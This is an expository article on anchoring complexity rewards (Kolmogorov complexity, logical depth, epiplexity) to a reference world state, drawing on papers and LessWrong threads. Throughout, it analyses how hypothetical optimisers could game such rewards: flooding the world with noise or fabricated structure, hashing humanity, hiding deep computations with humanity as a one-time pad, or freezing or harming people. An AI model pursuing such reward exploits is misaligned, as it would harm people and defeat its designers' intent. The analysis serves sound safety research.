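# Anchoring complexity rewards to a reference world state

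## Complexity rewards and the idea of a reference state

A complexity reward is a training signal that rises when an AI system's surroundings become more complex, meaning that a full description of them would take more information. A few researchers and forum writers have suggested such rewards as a safety measure. Forests, cities, languages and people are all complex, so a system rewarded for complexity might preserve them without being taught their value.

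The simplest complexity reward fails because, by the standard mathematical definition, random noise is more complex than any living thing. One attempted fix adds a reference state, also called the anchor, which describes the world at a chosen moment, usually when somebody switches the AI on. The reward compares every later state of the world with this description. It can be given either for complexity that the reference state lacks or for information about the reference state that the present world still holds. These two options push an AI in opposite directions, which causes much of the difficulty with the fix.

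There are few direct proposals of this kind, and most are forum posts rather than papers. The mathematics they rely on is much older and better established.

### Why reward complexity at all

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring in more reward. The reward is a number, and its designers choose how to compute it, but an agent can earn a high reward without serving the designers' purpose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares this with teaching to the test, where teachers work on scores instead of understanding once the exam score becomes the aim. It also argues that nobody could solve the problem by writing down a complete utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, because no physical computer could map and evaluate all the possibilities. If that is right, a designer who wants an AI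 to respect everything people care about cannot simply list those things, and a short formula that happens to cover them becomes more attractive.

Buckley, O'Hare and Collier (2022), in *How to Pick Strawberries Safely*, argue for basing a machine's reward on complexity. They start from Elon Musk's thought experiment in which a machine that maximises strawberry production levels whole cities to make room for farmland. They argue that the machine is dangerous because its creators chose the reward to suit themselves, which gives it no reason to respect the economy, society or the ecology around it. They propose drawing the reward from the environment instead. Biologists have described a tendency for living systems to grow more complex over time, so they hope that a machine rewarded for the complexity of what it sees will add to that complexity and avoid destroying what is already there. Their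 experiment, in a base-building computer game, measured how fast an agent learned and did not test whether it protected anything.

Musk has made a looser version of this argument. As Fortune (2023) reported, he expects a "maximally curious" AI to be about the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people. Interest is not the same thing as complexity, but the reasoning is similar. The argument is incomplete because Musk compares humanity only with bare rock. An agent that can build things could also compare humanity with whatever it could make out of the same matter.

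*Complexity based moral values*, an early LessWrong post by Dmytry, suggested that much of common-sense ethics rests on an intuitive, ill-defined notion of complexity. Happiness that comes from rich stimuli passing through rich neural circuitry seems good to us, while happiness produced by a wire, a resistor and a battery seems revolting, at least to Dmytry, because it is so simple and banal. The post also pointed out a formal similarity between complexity and moral intuition. The combined complexity of several things is close to the sum of their separate complexities if they have little in common, and less than the sum if they share a lot. Moral intuition seems to treat people in a similar way, since two copies of one person who diverged a few minutes ago do not obviously count double. Dmytry explicitly presented this as an observation about humans, not a design for an AI.

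Most replies were hostile, but some were good. One commenter said that people want you to be happy because you enjoy a work of art, not because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed this morning is prime. Dmytry answered that the arithmetic is trivial compared with the image recognition involved in enjoying art. The commenters then asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that made happiness depend on an enormously complicated but unrelated function, and presumably Dmytry would not. Another reply held that humans value complex things, but that this complexity results from what they value and is no reason to strive for complexity itself. Someone else made the point by distinguishing the claim "our values are complex" from "we value complexity".

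That distinction seems right, and it counts against every reward in this family, with or without an anchor. But it is a stronger objection to a theory of morality than to a safety measure. Complexity can work as a safeguard if an agent always loses reward by destroying what people value, even if people don't value complexity as such. An absolute complexity reward, which depends only on the complexity of the present state, cannot guarantee even that.

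### Kolmogorov complexity and the noise problem

Let p be the present state, a binary string describing the world at the moment of scoring. The Kolmogorov complexity of p, written K(p), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints p and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets out its main properties.

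Regular strings have low complexity. A string of ten thousand ones needs only a short loop and the number 10,000, and the first ten thousand binary digits of π need only a program for π and the same number. There is usually no shorter way to produce a string of coin tosses than to quote it in full. A counting argument proves this. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can have a program that short. With k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand shrinks by more than ten bits. Nearly every string is noise, and its complexity is about equal to its length, which is the maximum.

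For an agent with an absolute complexity reward, the best possible world is random noise. Producing it takes no skill, since any good source of randomness will do. Even a slight regularity lowers the reward. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits of complexity per toss, compared with one bit for a fair coin. The agent therefore has a reason to remove any statistical pattern it finds.

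Buckley and colleagues note that an image of a living system compresses well, because its structures repeat and follow rules, so Kolmogorov complexity ranks it below an image of random noise. They call this result absurd. It is absurd as an account of what people mean by "complex", but it follows from the definition, since K(p) counts every bit that a shortest program needs, whatever the bit is for. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a record of observations of the planets. Part of its shortest description is the law of gravity and the settings of the instruments, and the rest is measurement error. They call the first part meaningful and the second accidental, and K includes both. A commenter in the forum thread similarly noted that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy. Dmytry agreed, saying that you would score highest if something heated you to the greatest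 attainable temperature, or perhaps if it threw you into a black hole.

One natural response is to use a measure that scores noise low, and several exist. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann's "effective complexity" counts only the information in a thing's regularities. How to compute it is disputed, and Buckley and colleagues use a neural network as a stand-in. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) instead proposes rewarding an agent for getting better at compressing what it has observed. An agent sitting in the dark soon gets no reward because it has nothing left to learn, and an agent watching a screen of white noise gets none because there is nothing it can learn, a condition Schmidhuber calls boredom in both cases.

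Noise can be dealt with, but the agent is still free to build things that earn it reward. Critics have pointed out that an agent rewarded for compression progress could set up devices that encrypt long runs of ones and later reveal the keys. Each key would turn apparent noise into something very simple, so the agent would be rewarded for a discovery without having learned anything about the world. Patterns with a high effective complexity are harder to picture, but some arrangement of matter must score highest on any given measure, and there is no particular reason to expect that arrangement to contain forests or people. A reply to *Complexity based moral values* made the related point that we can treat all hot gas as one simple category, so that it counts for little, but the choice of categories is arbitrary, and somebody could equally well devise an elaborate classification of gases.

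We call all such products fabricated patterns, meaning noise or artificial structure that an agent makes because it scores well and that nobody values for any other reason.

K(p) is also a problem in practice, because no program can compute it for every p. Programs can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter descriptions, but in general nobody can tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest. Grünwald and Vitányi note that compression programs such as gzip give a usable estimate for many kinds of data. That is not very reassuring for a reward, because the agent chooses the data. gzip compresses the digits of π about as poorly as random digits, even though a short program prints them, so an agent whose reward came from gzip could fill the world with digits of π and score about as well as with coin tosses.

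### The anchor and its four quantities

A designer can anchor a complexity reward to a reference state, o, by using the same measure to ask how complex the world is to somebody who already knows o. Kolmogorov considered questions of this kind early on. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote him on the amount of information in a translation of a novel relative to the original, which he thought the older probabilistic theory could not clearly express. A translation is about as long as the novel, but a reader who has the original needs to learn much less from it.

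Four quantities describe how a present state p stands to a reference state o:

- **K(p)**, the complexity of the present state: the length of the shortest program that outputs p with no help.
- **K(p|o)**, conditional complexity: the length of the shortest program that outputs p when it receives o as a free input. It measures what is new.
- **K(o|p)**, lost information: the length of the shortest program that recovers o when it receives p. It measures what nobody could reconstruct from the present state any more.
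- **I(o:p)**, shared information: the bits that o and p have in common. In formulas it is K(p) − K(p|o), which comes to about the same as K(o) − K(o|p).

If nothing has changed, so that p equals o, the shortest program that produces p from o only has to copy its input, and both K(p|o) and K(o|p) are close to zero. If p is unrelated to o, having o as input doesn't help, so K(p|o) is about as large as K(p) and the shared information is about zero.

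That the two formulas for I(o:p) agree is not obvious. It follows from a theorem on the cost of describing both states together. One can describe o first and then say how to get from o to p, or start with p and say how to get from there to o. The theorem says that the two routes cost nearly the same:

K(o) + K(p|o) ≈ K(p) + K(o|p)

Rearranging gives K(p) − K(p|o) ≈ K(o) − K(o|p), so o contains about as much information about p as p does about o. Grünwald and Vitányi call it "quite remarkable" that this holds for individual objects. In Claude Shannon's probabilistic theory, the corresponding fact follows from rewriting averages. The algorithmic version has no averages, and its proof, which Péter Gács published in 1974, is difficult. The algorithmic version suits this problem because a designer with one world and one reference state has just two particular strings, whereas Shannon's mutual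 information is a property of probability distributions.

The sign "≈" marks a relation that is approximate for two reasons. First, the choice of programming language shifts every value of K by up to some constant, so an exact figure for a single short string means little. Second, the theorem holds to within a constant only if the free input is a shortest program for o. If the input is o itself, as in the definitions above, the error can grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved. For a trillion-bit description of the world, that logarithm is about 40, which is small enough to ignore.

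Rearranging the definition of shared information gives the identity on which the rest of the subject turns:

**K(p) = I(o:p) + K(p|o)**, up to these small terms.

The complexity of the present world p is the part it has kept from the reference state o plus the part that is new. Likewise, the complexity of the reference state is the part that survives plus the part that is gone, or K(o) = I(o:p) + K(o|p). An absolute complexity reward counts surviving and new bits equally, so it does little to protect what was there first. With an anchor, a designer can separate the two and reward only one of them.

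People have considered rewarding either K(p|o), which measures the new information in p, or I(o:p), which measures the information that survives from the reference state o. Because K(o) is fixed once the designer has chosen o, rewarding I(o:p) is equivalent to penalising lost information. The forum post *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* proposes a similar formula. It would have an extremely powerful machine maximise D(u) − D(u/h), where u describes the universe, h describes humanity at the time when somebody sets the objective, and D is logical depth, roughly the computing time it takes to unfold an object from a nearly shortest description. Replacing D with K, u with p and h with o gives K(p) − K(p|o), which is shared information. The two formulas are alike only in form, because depth measures time and K measures bits.

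### A forest in a thousand bits

An invented example, not taken from any of the proposals, illustrates the difference between the two rewards. Suppose a whole world fits into 1,000 bits. In the reference state, 400 of these describe a forest, and the other 600 are blank ground, all zeros. Suppose the 400 forest bits cannot be compressed further, so K(o) = 400. The example ignores the constants from the last section because they would outweigh everything else in a world this small.

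The agent has been at work for a while, and the world is now in one of five conditions.

| Present state | K(p) | K(p\|o), new | K(o\|p), lost | I(o:p), shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Levelled: all blank ground | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Forest kept, ground filled with noise | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Forest kept, 100 bits of natural growth | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |

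In every row, the first number equals the sum of the second and fourth, as the identity requires, and the third and fourth sum to the 400 bits of the reference state.

The absolute reward, K(p), penalises levelling the forest, as originally hoped, by dropping the score from 400 to 0. But it scores both noisy worlds at 1,000, even though the forest survives in only one of them. Even this tie depends on the assumption that the forest's 400 bits cannot be compressed, and real forests have plenty of redundancy. If a 250-bit program could reproduce the forest, writing noise over the trees would gain the agent 150 bits, and the all-noise world would score highest.

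Conditional complexity protects the forest less well. Untouched and levelled worlds both score 0, so the agent loses nothing by razing everything. It scores 600 if it keeps the forest and fills the rest of the world with noise, and 1,000 if it overwrites the forest too, because the forest occupies 400 bits that could hold something new.

Shared information reverses this ranking. The three worlds in which the forest survives all score 400, and the two in which it is gone score 0. Noise no longer earns a reward, but neither does the natural growth in the last row. Adding noise to the clearing doesn't lower the score either, so an agent with this reward has no reason to add it or avoid it.

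The four columns don't distinguish growth from noise of the same size. If the agent had scattered 100 random bits over the blank ground, the last row would still be 500, 100, 0, 400. The anchor separates what is new from what is old, but it doesn't measure whether what is new is any good.

When the AI is switched on, the present state is the reference state, so the conditional complexity K(p|o) is at its minimum and the shared information I(o:p) is at its maximum, K(o). An agent rewarded for conditional complexity can increase its reward only by making the world different from the reference state. An agent rewarded for shared information can do no better than keep the reward it starts with, so it has an incentive to stay close to the reference state. This second reward is already close to an impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how far its actions change the world from some baseline.

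Rewarding surviving and new bits equally just brings back K(p), by the identity, along with all its faults. Unequal weights work somewhat better. If a surviving bit earns two points and a new bit earns one, the all-noise world scores 1,000, while a world with the forest kept and the rest of the ground filled with noise scores 1,400. The agent then has a clear reason to spare the trees. But the forest with its natural growth scores only 900, and the quickest way to raise that score to the maximum is still to cover all the remaining ground with noise.

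## Rewarding complexity conditional on the reference state

An agent whose reward is K(p|o) earns nothing for what was already there. Suppose o describes a library and the agent builds a thousand copies of it. A program that receives o as input needs only an instruction to copy it and the number 1,000, so the conditional complexity barely increases. An absolute reward already gives almost nothing for the second copy, and conditioning on o removes the credit for the first one too. A mirror image of the library earns just as little, because a short program can compute it from the original.

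Random noise still earns the maximum reward. The counting argument that shows nearly all strings are incompressible still holds when every program receives o as input, because there are no more short programs than before and each still has only one output. A complete description of the Earth doesn't help predict the next trillion coin tosses, so an agent does best by filling the world with the results of new tosses.

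The agent also can't get much reward by thinking. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses the apparent paradox that no deterministic process can meaningfully increase Kolmogorov complexity, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. If o contains the axioms, a short program can list their consequences in a fixed order, so the first million theorems have almost no complexity conditional on o. The agent would get more reward for recording a few minutes of dice rolls, because their outcomes are random.

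### Counting only structure

The usual repair is to count the regularities in a description and leave out the accidental detail. Kolmogorov proposed a way of separating them in the 1970s, which Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, sets out. One can describe a string x in two parts. The first part describes a set S of strings that includes x, and this set is called the model. The second part says which member of the set x is, by giving its position in an ordered list. The total length is about

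K(S) + log₂|S|

where |S| is the number of strings in the set. Several models may bring this total close to K(x). The complexity K(S) of the simplest such model is the **sophistication** of x. Whoever uses the measure has to decide how close is close enough.

For a million coin tosses, the simplest good model is the set of all million-bit strings. Describing that set takes a few dozen bits, mostly to state the number one million, and another million bits pick out the actual sequence. The sophistication is the length of the model's description, so it is only a few dozen bits. A string of a million ones also has a sophistication of a few dozen bits, because its model contains only that string and no further bits are needed to pick it out. Writing down each coin toss twice creates a regularity, but the rule "every digit comes in pairs" is short and adds little sophistication. A string scores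 high only if its rules take many bits to describe. The model of a forest would include the anatomy of each species and how the species depend on one another. The exact position of every leaf would go into the bits that pick out the particular forest, which add nothing to the score.

Gell-Mann's effective complexity follows the same principle. It separates structure from noise, and *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) notes that the boundary between them is hard to define precisely.

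A designer would anchor either measure by supplying o as a free input and counting only the structure that o doesn't already contain. Noise and copies of the original would then both earn about nothing, which is an improvement on K(p|o). Unfortunately, ordinary growth would also earn very little. A new oak or a newborn child follows the same rules as the oaks or people in o, and its particulars, such as the mix of genes it inherited, count as accidental detail.

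A new kind of intricate machine would score well whether or not it was useful. Since the old forest earns nothing, the agent would have a reason to clear it if the machine needed the space. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that some strings have nearly the maximum sophistication, and that these encode the halting problem for smaller programs, which is the question of which ones eventually stop. The ideal world for this reward would be a table of these facts about computer programs, though an agent could not simply build it, because no algorithm can work them out in general.

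### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he set out in 1988, measures computing time instead of length. The abstract of his paper, which Jukic quotes in a blog post about neural networks, lists a random sequence, a sequence of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas as intuitively trivial, whereas the human body and the digits of π "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

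The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most d bits longer than the shortest one:

D(x) = min { running time of q : q outputs x, and length of q ≤ K(x) + d }

The allowance d is needed because the shortest program might be extremely slow while another program, two bits longer, finishes at once. Without a limit on length, every string would be shallow, since a program can always contain the whole string and print it. The definition treats short programs as plausible accounts of where x came from, and depth is the time that the most plausible accounts need.

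A string of n ones is shallow because a tiny loop prints it in about n steps. A random string of length n is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The program that quotes the string is therefore close to the shortest, and it also finishes in about n steps. A gas is shallow for the same reason, even if its particles have been colliding for billions of years. A program that replayed the collisions would have to specify exactly when to stop, and for an old gas this number takes about as many bits as quoting the final state.

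A deep string can be produced by a short program, but not quickly. One example is a string whose nth digit records whether the nth formula in some standard list of logical formulas can be made true. Programs that answer such questions, called satisfiability (SAT) solvers, are short compared with an endless list of answers, but as far as anyone knows they take a very long time on the hard cases.

Depth also has a conditional form, D(x/y), which is the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce x when given y as input. The program has to contain any information about x that y doesn't provide. A surprising event therefore makes the program longer, but it doesn't make the depth infinite, as one commenter on the proposal below feared it would.

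Bennett also proved a slow growth law, by which a fast process can turn shallow objects into deep ones only with small probability. Depth can disappear quickly, as when somebody burns a library, and copying a deep object is quick too. But an agent can't create new depth just by generating random bits, because new depth takes a lot of computing time. That makes depth much harder to fake than Kolmogorov complexity, though only for an agent that is short of time or hardware. An agent with a large computer can produce as much depth as its computing resources allow, and the measure doesn't take into account what the computer works on.

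*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* shows that depth and sophistication, which look unrelated, match closely after a change of scale. A string with a sophistication of k bits has a depth of about BB(k) steps, where BB is the busy beaver function. BB(k) is roughly the longest time that any program of up to k bits can run before it halts. It eventually outgrows every computable function, so even the age of the universe corresponds to a small k. If that is right, almost anything that a physical process can produce has very little sophistication, and a forest scores near the bottom of the scale, as the gas does. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) finds a similarly sharp threshold for effective complexity, beyond which a string must be extraordinarily deep.

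This matters because sophistication, which looks like the ideal repair, gives almost no information about the objects that the reward should protect. Bédard also shows that depth and sophistication diverge once both are given auxiliary information, by an amount that depends on how that information relates to the halting problem. An anchored reward therefore has more than one reasonable definition of "structure that is not already in o", and these definitions can disagree.

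### Observers with limited computing power

Another approach is to measure how much structure an observer with a fixed computing budget could learn. Finzi and colleagues call this quantity **epiplexity**, short for epistemic complexity. They take the model that gives the shortest total description of the data among those the observer has time to run, and define epiplexity as the information in that model. Time-bounded entropy is the information the model can't predict, which counts as random for that observer.

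In practice the observer can be a neural network. A rough estimate of how much the network has learned is the area between the curve of its prediction error during training and that curve's final level. This area is almost zero for random data, because the error doesn't fall, and small for very repetitive data, because the error falls at once. A more rigorous estimate adds up how far a student network's predictions differ from a teacher's as the student learns.

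Epiplexity ranks familiar things sensibly. Pictures of animals have a lot of learnable structure, while the same pictures with their pixels shuffled have practically none. Configuration files full of random keys score low, as do plain colour gradients. Epiplexity also handles pseudorandom data more sensibly than Kolmogorov complexity does. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed describe it completely. Epiplexity classes it as noise because an observer with limited time and no seed can't find any structure in it. An agent therefore can't earn reward by producing either random or pseudorandom noise.

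An agent rewarded for epiplexity can still earn a great deal by creating artificial structure. Finzi and colleagues stress that computation can create epiplexity. Their examples include Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules about neighbouring cells on a grid give rise to moving objects that interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited time would just run the rules, but one with less time has to learn the different kinds of object and how they behave, so it ends up with more structure than the rules contain. This is an advantage for people choosing data to train a model, which is the measure's intended use, but it would give the agent a reason to cover the planet in cellular automata. Finzi and colleagues are clear that the measure doesn't take into account whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, and it also doesn't take into account whether anybody wants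 it.

Anchoring should block some of this. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises and notes that if the learner receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data conditional on that code can collapse. Similarly, if the reference state included the rules of the Game of Life, and the observer knew to use them, patterns made with those rules would earn much less credit. But the agent could invent other rules. The anchor removes credit only for structure that the observer can readily derive from o, so a lot of useless structure would still earn credit.

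### A ratio of depths

The most developed proposal for rewarding conditional complexity uses logical depth. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post written after a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks what an all-powerful optimiser, or "supercontroller", should maximise if human history is to survive and continue. Let u be the state of the universe and h a description of humanity at a chosen time, so that they correspond to p and o. The proposed objective was

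f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

The author hoped that this would favour a future that was deep relative to human progress so far, but not as deep relative to all possible random starting points. Such a future would use the work that evolution and culture had already done, including human DNA, individual psychology and political structures. The author called the function quite conservative because it supposedly punishes any computation that doesn't take human history as its input, and suggested that it might even lead to "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life".

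A commenter called Manfred asked why the best future should contain any humans, when one could instead overwrite a brain with a SAT solver or make its neurons encode the running times of computer programs. The author replied that a SAT solver would increase D(u), which is in the denominator, so the score would fall.

This reply leaves out the numerator. If the solver's work doesn't draw on human history, having h doesn't speed it up, so D(u/h) rises along with D(u) and the ratio is about 1. A world that draws on human history scores less than 1, because somebody who already has h can skip part of the work. Random noise also scores about 1, since printing it takes equally long with or without h. The formula therefore gives a higher score to worlds in which humanity makes no difference, which is close to the reverse of what its author intended.

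Manfred accepted the reply for the moment and raised another dystopia, in which the supercontroller uses people as the parts of a giant computer. The author named it the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, where people are interchangeable cogs running somebody else's algorithm, and contrasted it with a Montessori World, where humanity is the algorithm and everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. The author claimed that the objective would favour the Montessori World, but then wondered whether the mathematics captured this. Manfred saw no reason to expect a predictable difference in depth at the level of fundamental physics. The factory looks simple only when described in terms of people and their jobs.

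The author then suggested that plain K(u/h) might produce a better Montessori World. It would not, because K(u/h) is the conditional complexity K(p|o), which the supercontroller would maximise with noise.

Another commenter gave a worse example. If people produce the most depth when they are in pain, because pain makes them think frantically, the supercontroller would create many people and torture them. The commenter also asked how the formula would rank two futures that differ only in whether the commenter stubs a toe a minute from now. The author answered that people stub their toes all the time and humanity survives, and that the proposal was meant to prevent extinction, not to bring about utopia. That reply is fair but incomplete, because the commenter's practical concern was that an objective that gets small choices wrong can't be tested on a weak AI first.

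Manfred's most precise argument borrowed from cryptography. A one-time pad is a long string of random digits that a sender combines with a message, digit by digit, so that only somebody with the same pad can recover the message. Suppose Alice combines a logically deep message with her pad and sends the resulting string. To Bob, who has neither the message nor the pad, it looks like noise. The string is shallow on its own, because the shortest way to produce it is to quote it. For somebody who has the pad, the shortest description is "compute the deep message, then combine it with the pad". Following those instructions takes a long time, so the string is deep relative to the pad.

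A supercontroller could use h in the same way. Manfred imagined it hiding deep computations in a human-shaped object, or in slight changes to cultural artefacts, where they would look like random variation to anyone without the original blueprint. D(u/h) would then be enormous and D(u) small, so the ratio could go far above 1, although the author had believed it always lay between 0 and 1.

In reply, the author argued that a random pad is shallow while humanity is deep, and that if y is incompressible then D(x) and D(x/y) are about equal. That holds when x is unrelated to y, but Alice made her string from the pad. Humanity's overall depth doesn't help either, because any detailed description of humanity also contains a great deal of incompressible detail, such as chance mutations, that could serve as a pad. The author did accept that there was "something seriously wrong" with the formulas.

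### From the ratio to a difference

By then the author had already tried one revision, (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u). Since D(h) is a fixed number, a supercontroller could raise this score by making D(u) as small as possible, for instance by reducing everything to noise. The next idea was to minimise D(u/h) alone, which the author saw might lead to "globe-flattening shallowness". The thread then arrived at the objective that *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* defends:

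g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

The author said this was "like the opposite" of the original proposal. The supercontroller was originally supposed to increase D(u/h), but now it is penalized for doing so. The new objective measures how much computing time h saves in producing u, so it is the depth counterpart of shared information.

The post supports conditioning on the reference state by comparing two futures. In future Q, the processes that make up humanity continue for a couple of thousand years. In future R, geometric crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, which spreads through the galaxy. The post compares the two worlds at moments when they are equally deep, so only D(u/h) can make their scores differ. In Q, the quickest way to produce the world is to continue from h, so starting from h saves time. In R, the supercontroller has overwritten everything humanity had done, so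 starting from h saves no time and g is close to zero, lower than in Q.

That ranking seems right, but it doesn't follow that the supercontroller would want humanity to continue. For example, suppose that reproducing human history up to the present takes 99 units of computing time and writing out any finished world takes 1, so D(h) is 100.

| World u | D(u) | D(u/h) | Ratio D(u/h) / D(u) | Difference g(u) |
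|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity untouched | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Humanity continues for another 900 units | 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 99 |
| Humanity frozen, 900 units of fractal grey goo beside it | 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 99 |
| People overwritten by an unrelated SAT solver | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Deep message hidden with h as the pad | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −999 |

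The difference is clearly a better objective than the ratio. It gives no credit to the SAT solver or the noise, and it heavily penalises the pad trick. But it gives the same score to a humanity that continues, one that has stopped, and one frozen next to a heap of goo.

The frozen world comes from the discussion under the post. A commenter pointed out that the supercontroller could increase g in two ways, and that it might find it easier to raise D(u) than to lower D(u/h), for example by putting people into stasis pods and superheating the moon. The author replied, correctly, that heat is entropy and not depth, so a hot moon adds nothing. But the author added that one could "do better" by freezing humanity and making fractal grey goo, in which case D(u/h) would be something like D(u) − D(h). That gives g ≈ D(h), which is about the score before anybody was frozen, so making the goo would neither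 improve the supercontroller's score nor reduce it much.

In general, somebody without h can first compute h and then take the quickest route from h to u. If the two programs together are nearly as short as the shortest program for u, which is the case when u still determines h, the time needed, and therefore D(u), is at most about D(h) + D(u/h). This means g is at most about D(h). The author had already given much the same inequality in the first thread. Since the world contains h on the day the supercontroller starts, g begins near its ceiling.

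On the busy beaver scale, g is even less favorable to progress. The author had treated depth as additive for the sake of intuition, but Bédard shows that on this scale the depth of a pair of objects is the greater of one object's depth and the other's depth relative to it. If u still contains h, D(u) is therefore the greater of D(h) and D(u/h). An untouched humanity again scores about D(h). But if humanity went on to produce something deeper than its whole history so far, D(u) and D(u/h) would be equal and g would fall to zero. This would take an almost unimaginable amount of computation, so it is hardly a practical worry, but it shows that g doesn't reward continuing.

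One respondent questioned the ranking of Q over R. If humanity builds an unsafe supercontroller and the supercontroller builds the crystals, then the crystals are also a product of human history, and knowing h should help to compute them. The author answered that h helps only if humanity is on the most efficient route to R. If some other process leads to the same crystals faster, that process determines D(u), and knowing h saves no computation.

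Unfortunately, this answer also applies to Q. A commenter observed that physics and human brains are both very inefficient computers, so the quickest path to any future would probably bypass them. The author suggested measuring depth on a universal machine that simulates physics, because no computer built within physics could be more efficient than physics itself. Brains might move to better hardware, provided the process they carry out survived. The author also proposed a variant, D*, which averages over many ways of producing u instead of taking only the fastest.

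*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that changing the universal machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant, but can alter logical depth by a multiplicative factor. If that factor is larger for some worlds than for others, the choice of machine can change which world ranks higher.

### Hashing humanity

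A commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* objected that g would reward a supercontroller for repeatedly hashing h, or "key-stretching" it, and filling the universe with copies of the output. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Key stretching, which websites use to protect passwords, repeats the scrambling many thousands of times so that each guess takes an attacker longer. Another commenter explained that a universe can be much easier to compute with h than without it even if the computation uses none of the interesting features of h.

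The author first answered that the outcome depends on whether the hashed value is algorithmically random. If it is, the value has no description shorter than itself, so a program can just quote it. That makes the value shallow, and the supercontroller gains nothing. The author also objected that hashing once and tiling the universe with the result would give the universe only finite depth, so it couldn't be the maximum. A commenter replied that the tiling wasn't meant literally and that it would be "more hash stretching all the way".

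The first answer works against ordinary hash functions, because they produce only a few hundred bits, which a program could quote and then copy across the sky in very little time. It doesn't work against a function that scrambles h while keeping all of its information. The supercontroller could write out every stage of a long scramble until the result was far larger than h. It would not be algorithmically random, because h and a short program generate all of it. If no equally short description avoids h, somebody without h would have to reconstruct human history first. With 900 units of scrambling, D(u) is 1,000, D(u/h) is 901 and g is 99.

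So the objection is slightly overstated. By these estimates, hashing humanity scores no higher than leaving it alone, because both reach the same ceiling. But a tie is still bad, because a supercontroller that maximises g has no reason to prefer a world where everybody is alive to one where nobody is. If the scrambled version were even slightly easier to maintain, the supercontroller would choose it.

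### Whether h does all the work

A different commenter asked what the formula was for. The author claimed only that g would keep humanity in existence, and the commenter argued that it does so because the formula includes h, a description of humanity. Since h is then "doing almost all of the work", the commenter asked why one shouldn't simply program the machine not to let h cease to exist.

The author replied that nobody knows how to specify formally what is essential about humanity, but that it should be easier to describe everything that might be relevant, such as biology, culture and the whole historical record. That description would include human values, even if nobody could point to them. The commenter answered that one could just as well order the machine to preserve this larger description. The commenter conceded that the formula avoids having to define "cease to exist", but considered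 that a small problem compared with specifying h. The commenter also thought the formula adds a risk, since a machine maximising g might concentrate on parts of h unrelated to what makes us human.

The objection is mostly right. In the table, leaving humanity untouched earns the top score of 99, so a plain order to preserve h would lead to a world that ties for best under g. It would also rule out the hashed world, on any normal understanding of "preserve".

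Still, I would not dismiss the definition of ceasing to exist as a minor detail.

The world changes every second, so the exact state h is gone almost immediately, and a machine told to preserve it needs a measure of how much has survived. An anchored reward provides one, but depth is a poor choice of complexity measure for it. By Bédard's rule, the depth of a collection on the busy beaver scale depends on its deepest member, so a supercontroller could keep that member, destroy the rest of h and still get nearly the full score. Measuring complexity in bits avoids this problem because the complexities of unrelated things add up, so losing any one of them lowers the total.

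## Rewarding information shared with the original state

An agent rewarded for I(o:p), the information that the present state p shares with the reference state o, starts with the maximum reward, K(o), and loses one point for each bit of o that can no longer be recovered from p.

*Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) shows that the information a finite string shares with another sequence, even an infinite one, is at most the string's own complexity plus a constant. An agent that kept adding matter and pattern forever would therefore earn no more than one that left the world alone.

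Shared information also can't exceed K(p), because a simple world can't contain much information about a complicated one. By another of Vereshchagin's theorems, if a program prints an infinite sequence, the information that sequence shares with any other is at most about the program's length in bits. A fractal generated by a 10,000-bit program can therefore share at most about 10,000 bits with a forest, even if the fractal covers a galaxy.

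An agent that writes out every possible string of 400 bits earns almost no reward for it, even though one of the strings is a perfect description of the 400-bit forest from the earlier example. A very short program can print all the strings, and anyone who wanted the forest back would still need 400 bits to specify which string to pick.

### Why fabrications share so little with the original

An agent might still hope to replace the forest with something equally complex that happens to resemble it. A law usually called conservation of information rules this out in practice. It was first known in Claude Shannon's probabilistic theory, as the **data processing inequality**. If X and Y are random variables and T is any way of processing Y, then

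I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y))

In Shannon's theory, this is because mutual information depends only on probabilities. Renaming the outcomes of Y doesn't change it, and merging some of them can reduce it but never increase it.

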